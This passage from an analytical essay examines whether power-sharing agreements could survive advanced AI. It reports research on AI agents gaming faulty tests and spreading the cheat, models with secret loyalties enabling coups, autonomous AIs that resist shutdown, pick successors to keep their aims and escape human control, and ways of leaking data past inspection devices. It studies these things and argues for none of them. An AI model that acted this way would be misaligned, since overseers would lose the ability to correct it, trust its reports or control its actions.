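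In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report a disagreement about how much difference leaders' ageing and death make. Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer if nobody aged.

Sandberg explained the estimate in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). It comes from a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor such as age changes the risk of an event, in this case losing power. The risk is high for a new dictator, falls as the dictator removes competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Removing the effect of age lengthens an average reign of about 12 years by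 a third. The gain is that small because relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right. Sandberg's figure is an average over many dictators, most of whom would have lost power anyway. Stalin and Mao had already survived the dangerous early years and removed their rivals, and for rulers like them death may have been the main remaining threat. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

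A small increase in the average reign can also come with a large increase in the share of very long ones. If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, which is a simplification, raising the average from 12 years to 16 would raise the share of dictators who last 50 years from about 1.5 per cent to more than 4 per cent. The average would be a poor guide for a state that shares power with one of these dictators. The dictators in Sandberg's data also depended on people who could turn on them. If AI made those people unnecessary, ageing would account for more of the remaining risk of losing power.

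### Longer lives and term limits

Nyrup finds in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes this rise mainly to medicine and to dictators' growing skill at keeping power, and links it to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

However, a dictator who does not age differs from an old one, who has few years left. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, finds that growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens. This is to be expected, since rulers have little reason to invest in years they won't see. A treatment that added decades of healthy life might therefore make a dictator a better steward of the economy but also a more dangerous partner, because a ruler with 50 more years to live would benefit for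 longer from both economic growth and seizing a neighbour's half of the territory.

Elections replace leaders without waiting for them to die, which is why the average age of democratic leaders has barely changed. Both studies by Jones and Olken also found that democracies change less than autocracies when a leader dies. Power-sharing between two democracies would therefore probably weaken only slightly if their leaders stopped ageing. But their voters would stop ageing too, and Finnveden and colleagues list generational replacement among the reasons democracies change their views. Sandberg doubts that long-lived societies become rigid and points to northern Europe, but few people reach 100 even there, so the comparison is weak evidence about lives of 300 years.

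For people who hold on to jobs indefinitely, Sandberg suggests term limits, perhaps of a century. But a term limit works only if somebody can make the ruler leave. China abolished its limit of two consecutive presidential terms in 2018, and Xi Jinping is now in his third. Rivals could write limits for each other into a power-sharing deal, as Bosnia's parties did with the eight-month rotating chair of the presidency, but something would have to enforce those clauses too. Longer lives would do the most damage in countries where no court or party can remove the ruler, because only death ends a ruler's tenure there.

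Even ordinary lifespans may be too long for turnover to help if AI speeds up events. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI able to do everything people can do would make technology and the balance of power change much faster than they do today. A government that got a bad deal could wait four years for its partner's next election, but by then the partner might have an unbeatable lead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs' division of space becomes irreversible after only about a year.

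### An AI that speaks for a dead ruler

A ruler could also try to keep governing after death. Written instructions have always been a poor way to do this because they leave too much out. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which does not record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about new technologies. An AI could spend years asking a ruler about difficult cases, and later predict what the ruler would have wanted in situations nobody had foreseen. If it ever becomes possible to simulate a person's brain in detail, the ruler's successors could consult a simulation of the ruler.

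If an AI carries on a dead leader's aims, whether power changes hands depends on whether the living can overrule the AI. If the next president can ignore it, the AI is a well-informed adviser, and power has still changed hands. If nobody can correct it or switch it off, it is an autonomous AI agent with the dead leader's aims, and the country's partner is now sharing power with an AI.

The partner might at first welcome an AI that stays faithful to the ruler's agreement, because no successor will disown it. But the AI would be equally faithful to the ruler's other intentions. If the ruler had meant to take the partner's half as soon as it was safe, the AI would still be looking for the opportunity a hundred years later.

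### Copies, backups and majority votes

Autonomous AI agents have no natural lifespan. An AI's software and memories are digital files, so it can keep exact copies of itself on several continents and start one whenever another is lost. Destroying one data centre therefore removes only some of the AI's hardware, and does not end its rule the way assassination ends a king's.

Tiny faults in storage could still build up over a very long life. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them and accept whatever most of them contain. Suppose that each of three copies gets a given item wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that an error in one copy does not make an error in another any more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or when all three are, which happens with probability

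3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies the figure drops to about 0.001 per cent. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that as a calculation gets longer, the number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of its length, so even a huge calculation stays affordable.

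AIs like these have no reason to wait for each other to die. An AI that expects to last indefinitely is like the ruler with another century in office. Unless it cares much less about the distant future than about the present, even a small yearly gain from winning a war will eventually outweigh the losses from fighting it. But it also has more to lose if the war goes badly or the rival survives to retaliate, because its future is long. Neither AI has to worry about the other's successor, as long as both keep the aims they had when they made the deal.

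Backups protect an AI better against accidents than against an enemy. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI could last for millions of years, but they assume that it has no military or economic rival. An AI that shares power has a rival, which may be able to find and destroy every copy.

The arithmetic of majority votes also depends on the errors being independent. This is reasonable for small hardware faults, but copies of the same AI share all of its weaknesses, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Suppose each copy still errs 1 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from a flaw that affects all three at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.51 per cent of the time, 17 times as often as before, and adding copies cannot bring that below 0.5 per cent. A rival would have a strong reason to search for such a flaw. An AI could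 defend itself by consulting systems with different designs or training, but these may also disagree about what it should want.

### Aims that shift through learning

Error correction keeps a file unchanged, but an AI that never changed would soon be out of date. It has to learn about the world, including what its rival is doing, and learning might change its aims even if every computer works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues think this depends partly on how an AI stores its aims. If they sit in a separate part of the system, new facts may not change them. If they are spread across many habits of thought, as people's values seem to be, new experience could shift them. An AI's aims could also change if its understanding of the ideas behind them changes. An AI that had promised to respect a partner's territory might come to understand "territory" differently once both were building in space.

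Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences against drift. An institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier, tested version, or have less experienced versions supervise the ones that have learned more. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. If an argument kept misleading copies, it could stop its AIs from encountering that argument, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technological progress. They think it more likely than not that such measures could practically eliminate drift, but admit that they cannot rule out every source of it. Some of the measures would also be deeply wrong if the AIs turned out to have feelings.

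These defences are harder to maintain when power is shared. An AI that keeps resetting itself loses some of what it has learned, and one that halts research falls behind a rival that continues it. Caplan describes a similar dilemma for totalitarian states that exist alongside freer ones. To keep up with them, totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to outside influences, which may weaken those leaders' faith in the system. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks news of how much better life was elsewhere helps explain why successors such as Khrushchev loosened control.

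Drift in an AI's aims would be something like a succession, but harder for the other side to manage. Everyone hears when a president dies, and foreign governments study the new one closely. An AI whose aims had changed would have the same name and memories, and might not have noticed the change itself. Its partner would face the risk that the changed AI disowns their deal, without knowing when the change might come. The new aims could be friendlier, but the partner couldn't plan on that.

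### New models every few months

One reply is that AIs already stay in use for much less time than politicians stay in office. Companies replace their leading models every few months, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last. If this continued, an AI that seized a share of power would have less time to benefit from it than almost any king had.

When a company retires an AI model, people choose its replacement and decide how to train it, and the old model has no part in either decision. This counts as turnover, and a government could use it to replace an AI that had become too hostile to a partner. But an AI that people can replace this way is still under their control, so it would not be dividing up the world on its own behalf.

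An autonomous AI agent would choose its own replacement and would have good reason to choose one with the same aims, because a successor that wanted something else would stop pursuing those aims. A dictator who wants a loyal heir has to pick from the people available, without being sure that the heir will be loyal. An AI could test thousands of candidates, reject them all and keep its current version running in the meantime. Each new version might be far more capable than the last, but the partner would still see it as the same ruler, growing stronger.

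People do not yet know how to make sure that a new AI has the aims they intend, and an AI that designs its own successor may have the same problem. It might then put off the upgrade or accept a successor whose aims are only roughly right. In the second case, some turnover would return by accident, and the partner would have had no more say in it than the AI did.

Control over replacement could also pass from people to AIs while the release schedule stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, DeepCent's staff formally replace Deep-1 with Deep-2, but Deep-1 does much of the work of building its successor. To tell who controlled the replacement, a partner would have to find out whether the staff could have chosen a model that Deep-1 did not want.

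## Dependence on soldiers, officials and workers

Even a president who expects to stay in office for decades needs the consent of soldiers, officials and workers to seize a partner's half of a shared territory. If AI could do their work, the president might no longer need their consent.

### Orders, allies, taxes and votes

Soldiers can refuse to fight. Suppose an attack needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is

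0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the president will probably meet at least one refusal, even though each commander is very likely to obey. Real commanders watch one another, so a single refusal may come to nothing or may set off a mutiny. The president cannot know which in advance, and may decide not to give the order at all.

Dictators need fewer people's consent, but they still need some. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, study the deals dictators make with their allies. Because such governments work in secret, the allies struggle to tell whether the dictator is keeping the deal. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease this problem only while the allies could credibly rebel. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly argues that institutions bind a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes them possible challengers.

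Fearon's calculation also applies to a dictator and the allies who could rebel. If a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.4 and cost the allies 0.1 of the spoils, they will not accept a share smaller than 0.3. If machines guarded the palace and the probability fell to 0.1, rebellion would be worth nothing to them. The dictator could then stop sharing, though the council might continue to meet.

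Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states came to educate their citizens and give them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even routine tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced to. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend not to listen to them as much. In most other countries, a ruler who starts an unpopular war risks losing the tax revenue that pays for it.

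Voters can punish a leader who breaks a promise. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) studies leaders who make a public threat and then back down. The punishment they face at home is called an *audience cost*. A leader who would be punished heavily for bluffing is easier to believe, and the same reasoning can be applied to promises. In the earlier example, A is about to grow stronger and will soon be able to gain 0.2 by breaking a deal that gives it 0.6. If A's leader would lose the equivalent of 0.3 at the next election for breaking the deal, the leader will keep it. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to attack while it is still strong.

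When leaders depend on many people, they have to take account of what those people want. This usually favours peace, because the same people would fight the war and pay for it, but a partner in a power-sharing deal can't count on that. Voters might cheer a successful conquest, or punish a leader for keeping a deal they hate. Soldiers and officials can wreck an agreement that their leaders have signed, as Hutu extremists did with Rwanda's Arusha Accords.

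### An army loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint even in established democracies. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors.

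The most obvious risk is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI obey orders, and in a crisis few people may object. Forethought gives the example of robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

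Suppose copies of one AI replace the 20 commanders, and this AI has a 5 per cent chance of refusing the order to attack. If all the copies receive the same order in the same circumstances, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all of them obey rises from 36 per cent to about 95 per cent. The leader could also test the order privately on a copy first and have the AI retrained if it refused, which nobody can do with human officers.

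AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI to make the next model loyal to him or her, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those that an army buys. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, Dr Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project, does this. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and takes over as head of state. A foreign government that had a power-sharing deal with this President would have relied on a promise from someone who did not control the army.

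The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to advanced AI. A few executives or officials might have AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military systems. Even if the army had not automated anything, they could secretly build a force of their own.

All three could also help a leader break a deal with a foreign partner, and the leader could become the only person who has to agree to the attack. The partner does benefit a little, because a leader with a perfectly obedient army can also keep promises to withdraw or disarm without fear that a general will sabotage them. But the partner then depends entirely on what that leader wants, and on the leader staying in power.

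### Building refusal into the machines

Forethought recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, adopt security measures that even senior executives cannot get around, and share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments strengthen their oversight of AI projects, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they think that work begun early enough could reduce the risk to very low levels.

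These measures would let machines refuse orders, as soldiers can now. Using several suppliers could make complete obedience much less likely. Suppose that each supplier's military AI refuses an unlawful attack half the time. With one supplier, the leader has a 50 per cent chance of complete obedience. If the attack needs AI from five suppliers, and their systems refuse independently of each other, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. An AI that refused unlawful orders might protect a power-sharing deal better than soldiers do, provided the deal was part of the law it followed.

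However, generals may not want AI that second-guesses them. According to Forethought, the military AI of 2025 was designed only to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The recommendations are also aimed mainly at democracies. If a democracy adopted them while sharing power with a dictatorship that did not, only the democracy's leader would face any resistance at home. The democracy would have good reason to require such safeguards in the deal, but it would need a way to check that the other side's AI could refuse orders.

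### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and his co-authors describe how the same restraint could disappear without anyone planning to seize power, a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. People have some of their influence over governments and markets through explicit choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and the rest because they are needed. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

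Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and they would have less say over what the economy produces. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, so the government would lose a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. AI would also take over policing and defence, and would draft laws too complicated for most people to follow. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

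Competition makes this hard to resist. A country or company that keeps people in jobs AI does faster may fall behind its rivals. Obvious remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, because every AI could do its job well while the institutions they run gradually stop doing what people want. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

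In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson finds much of this persuasive as an account of how most people could lose power, but not of how everyone could. He points out that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and that AI could invest it for them. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies would keep their formal powers. If their AI was truthful, it would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

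Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they control it. A ministry's AI might likewise be aligned to the ministry rather than the minister. He noted that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the money is spent. Another reader objected that English kings had not lost their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a scenario in which AI takes over some countries violently and others then surrender peacefully.

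Another of the paper's authors suggested in the same discussion that leaders might knowingly give up control. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI would take over and do as it pleased. As more leaders accepted such offers, the others would find it harder to compete without doing the same.

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. These scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies have usually responded to new technologies. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it is only partly reassuring for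 power-sharing, because a government facing unrest at home may be unable to keep its promises abroad.

Others doubt that the outcome would be so bad. Responding to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution, a change most people don't regard as a tragedy. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Neither argument shows that rulers would still be restrained, though. Kulveit and Davidson largely agree that ordinary people would lose their leverage over those in charge, and that loss alone would weaken a deal between governments. It is much less certain whether those in charge would then lose control to AI.

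### From governments to AIs, one task at a time

Sharing power with a rival could push a government to give up control to AI. Suppose that A and B each hold half of a territory, and each can hand its planning, administration and defence to AI. If only one government does this, it grows stronger and raises its share to 0.7, but its leaders and citizens keep only 80 per cent of the say over how that share is used. They control 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the territory. If both governments do it, each keeps half the territory and its people control 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The table gives the fraction of the territory that people on each side control, with A's first.

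| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.56 |
| **A hands over to AI** | 0.56, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A and B each do better by handing over, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends up with 0.40, although both would have preferred 0.50. Humans no longer control the remaining 0.20, even though no AI has attacked anyone. If the two governments faced the same choice ten times, and people lost a fifth of their remaining control each time, each side's people would end up controlling about 5 per cent of the territory.

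This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Davidson thinks leaders could probably escape it because they would face it repeatedly, so each could respond if the other handed over too much. But they would have to notice in time, and a government that has dismissed its officials cannot quickly replace them. When he tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines that rivals fail to cooperate because neither will let the other's AI inspect its training data and code.

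The treaty between A and B need not change throughout, and the same two governments would still be its parties, with their leaders signing any amendments. But at some point neither government could switch off its AI without losing the ability to collect taxes or defend itself. Judged by who can switch off whom, the governments would no longer be in charge, and two sets of AI would be sharing the territory.

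Rival governments could try to slow the replacement of people with AI by agreeing to keep people in certain posts, especially those whose holders could stop an attack. A government that did this alone would be at a disadvantage, but neither would fall behind if both did. The people in these posts would need real authority, because they could not restrain anyone who was able to bypass them. The agreement would also require both sides to give up a lot if AI did the work much better, and both would be tempted to cheat.

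### Would an AI's copies argue with each other?

Autonomous AI agents would at first depend on people to build their chips and repair their power stations, but that dependence may not last. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers, although robots would also have to become much more capable. After that, an AI's soldiers, officials and workers could all be copies of itself, which would restrain it only if they could disagree with it.

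Carl Shulman gave an early argument that brain emulations would disagree very little. These are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

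Much of the advantage comes from deleting copies that do not object. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the most productive and delete the rest. An emulation that minded being deleted would try to escape, so groups of emulations that did not mind would be cheaper to run and would win most of the work. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another.

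The same methods would produce reliable soldiers and officials. A superorganism could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively and then make billions of copies of it. The superorganism would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before experience could change the copy's views. Shulman thought such copies could staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. The copies would be unlikely to refuse an order that the original had agreed to.

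Shulman also expected superorganisms to be more willing to go to war. He imagined a power that could destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a terrible prospect for people, who would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would simply make new copies once it had replaced the hardware.

A government that depended less on soldiers, officials and workers would have a lower cost of war, in Fearon's terms, which would shrink the bargaining range. If A and B each lost only 0.01 of the prize by fighting instead of 0.1, the range would narrow from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. By Powell's condition, a sudden shift in power of more than 0.02 could then be enough to break a deal, such as a new weapon that raised A's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.63. The cost of war would probably not fall that far, because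 destroyed data centres and power stations would be a real loss.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observed that in nature and in human organisations, loyalty and shared values are strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. A brain is better integrated than a family, for example, and a firm better than a nation. He thought this was because shared values are hard to maintain. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they learn, so finding and removing every difference could take a great deal of effort.

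Replacing all the copies with one standard version would avoid the problem, but Hanson argued that it would hold back innovation. Copies that had spent years on different jobs would have learned different things, which might be hard to merge. A single version might be fairly good at every job but worse at each one than a specialist. Hanson also thought that contracts and property rights could achieve most of Shulman's gains with fewer drawbacks, since an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it. He accepted that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

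Identical values do not guarantee agreement either, since copies that each most want computing power for themselves would be rivals. Shulman's argument depends on the copies caring about a common project, and an AI that chose its own workforce would presumably select copies that do. His argument seems stronger for an AI's army than for its civilisation as a whole, because soldiers can be short-lived and nearly identical, while an AI that ran mines, laboratories and colonies for centuries would probably need specialists it could not easily replace. If those specialists came to want different things, the AI might face something like internal politics.

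### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Experiments on current AI agents offer some evidence about whether copies behave alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in each round it took part in. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it.

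In the first experiment, only 7 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put copies of the same model into teams that shared a record of each member's work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

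Rejecting the cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that it had.

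Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

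These results count against the idea that copies of an AI will always act together. The copies in a network had the same training and instructions, but some cheated and others did not, depending on what their neighbours had done. The 20 copies that replaced the army's commanders might therefore split if they were in different places and had seen different things. But imitation also made the agents more alike. In the teams where a cheat had been accepted, nearly all the agents broke a rule they rarely broke alone. A rival might be able to change the behaviour of many of an AI's copies by planting one example in their shared records. The AI's owner or ruler could also use this tendency to keep the copies obedient.

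The experiments provide little evidence about loyalty, because the agents had nothing to gain for themselves and nobody asked them to choose between their group and a rival. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80 per cent of the agents were copies of one model. Behaviour also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

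A Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs showed something closer to internal politics. The agents were told not to cheat, but 14 per cent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Once one agent had found a way to pass off false proofs, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. tbreak reports that about 24 per cent of the agents resisted by checking the false proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part. Such dissent is not guaranteed. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents that misbehaved, and there is so far no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it.

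DeepMind's dissenting agents failed because they could not enforce their objections. Soldiers who refuse to fight can stop a war because their ruler has nobody else to send. An AI, by contrast, could delete a copy that refused and start another within seconds. A rival could therefore rely on such refusals only if the objecting copies controlled something the AI needed.

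## Promises backed by inspection or by readable code

If a leader's army obeys every order, nobody at home can stop the leader from breaking a deal. The other side then has to check for itself whether the leader is keeping it. Governments have long made such checks easier by letting each other's inspectors in. Autonomous AI agents might go further and show each other the code that makes their decisions.

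### Inspectors, parliaments and small steps

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose that A could gain 0.2 of a disputed territory by secretly building weapons, but would lose 0.1 if B found out in time. If inspectors find the weapons with probability *q*, A can expect to gain

(1 − *q*) × 0.2 − *q* × 0.1,

which is negative once *q* is above two-thirds. If the weapons would win A another 0.4 instead, inspectors would have to find them more than 80 per cent of the time. Inspection therefore has to be better when cheating could bring a decisive advantage, as it might with advanced AI.

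The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, depended on inspections. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years while each other's inspectors watched, and each country posted inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2019 the United States left the treaty over a Russian missile that it said violated the agreement. Russia denied the violation.

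Ratification also gives a partner evidence that a government will keep its promise. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so a ratified treaty has support beyond one leader, and the public debate over it makes it more politically damaging for a leader to break. But a treaty can work for a while without ratification. The Senate never approved the SALT II arms treaty of 1979, yet the American and Soviet governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

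Rivals can also carry out a deal in stages. If each side scraps a third of its weapons and lets the other check before either continues, a side that cheats gains only a small lead before its partner stops. For the same reason, peace was possible in Powell's theory with three small shifts in power but not with one large shift. The last stage is the riskiest because the partner has no further cuts to withhold, so inspections need to continue after it.

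### Counting chips

Training a leading AI model takes a great many specialised chips, and a few companies control the supply, which would help governments that wanted to limit each other's AI. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI in *How to Catch a GPU*. Inspectors would have to follow new chips from the factory, watch them at declared sites and find any undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors could do the first two jobs, if necessary by halting production or switching off whole data centres. Finding undeclared sites is harder and gets less attention in the eight proposals than watching declared ones.

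Larger data centres are easier to find. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if somebody tried to hide them. They also estimate that around a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner.

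Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, so a limit that is adequate today may be too generous in a few years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore argues that a lasting halt would have to cover research as well, and lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Finding out what a few researchers have worked out is much harder than counting chips.

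### A device that neither side has to trust

When a rival monitors a declared data centre, the owner has to show what the chips are doing without giving away its AI or its customers' data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

The device computes a *hash* of the data that passes through it. A hash is a short string that changes if the data is altered and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculations to see whether they give the same results, so the inspectors learn whether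 the records were true without reading them.

They would not need to check everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching the owner.

Each side might still suspect the other of tampering with the device. Cankaya and colleagues therefore split the light in its optical cables, so that each side gets a copy of the signals and can check the other's equipment. The device also overwrites parts of each message where a cheat could hide information with random numbers. To produce each number, both sides commit to a number of their own before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

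The owner could still smuggle information out in the AI's answers. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results, so the checkers have to tolerate small differences, and the owner could use these to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte in under three days, enough to hold a large AI model. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The researchers had not built the device when they described it, but they expected a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. Even a perfect version would not reveal what happens at data centres where it isn't installed.

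If neither side trusts such methods, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a cruder one, in which states disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. The states would lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

AI could make inspection cheaper by reading more satellite images, code and shipping records than any human inspectorate could. It might also keep secrets better than people can. Human inspectors remember what they see, but an AI could examine a rival's secret files in a sealed building, report only whether the rival had broken the rules, and then be deleted. Both governments would first have to agree that the inspecting AI was honest. They would also have to want an inspection agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial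 Superintelligence*, but admit that the political will for it did not yet exist.

### Programs that read each other

Inspectors can tell a government what its rival has, but not what the rival's leader will decide next year. An AI's decisions come from a file that another AI could, at least in principle, read. Game theorists have studied what rational players could achieve if they could read each other's code.

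Their usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A and B each choose whether to keep a deal (cooperate) or break it (defect). A's payoff is listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier game about handing work over to AI, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

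Suppose that two players each submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and then makes a move. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could have scored more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

CliqueBot is the simplest program that makes cooperation stable. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and get 3 each. If A replaced its CliqueBot with anything else, B's CliqueBot would defect and A would score at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and nobody punishes a defector afterwards.

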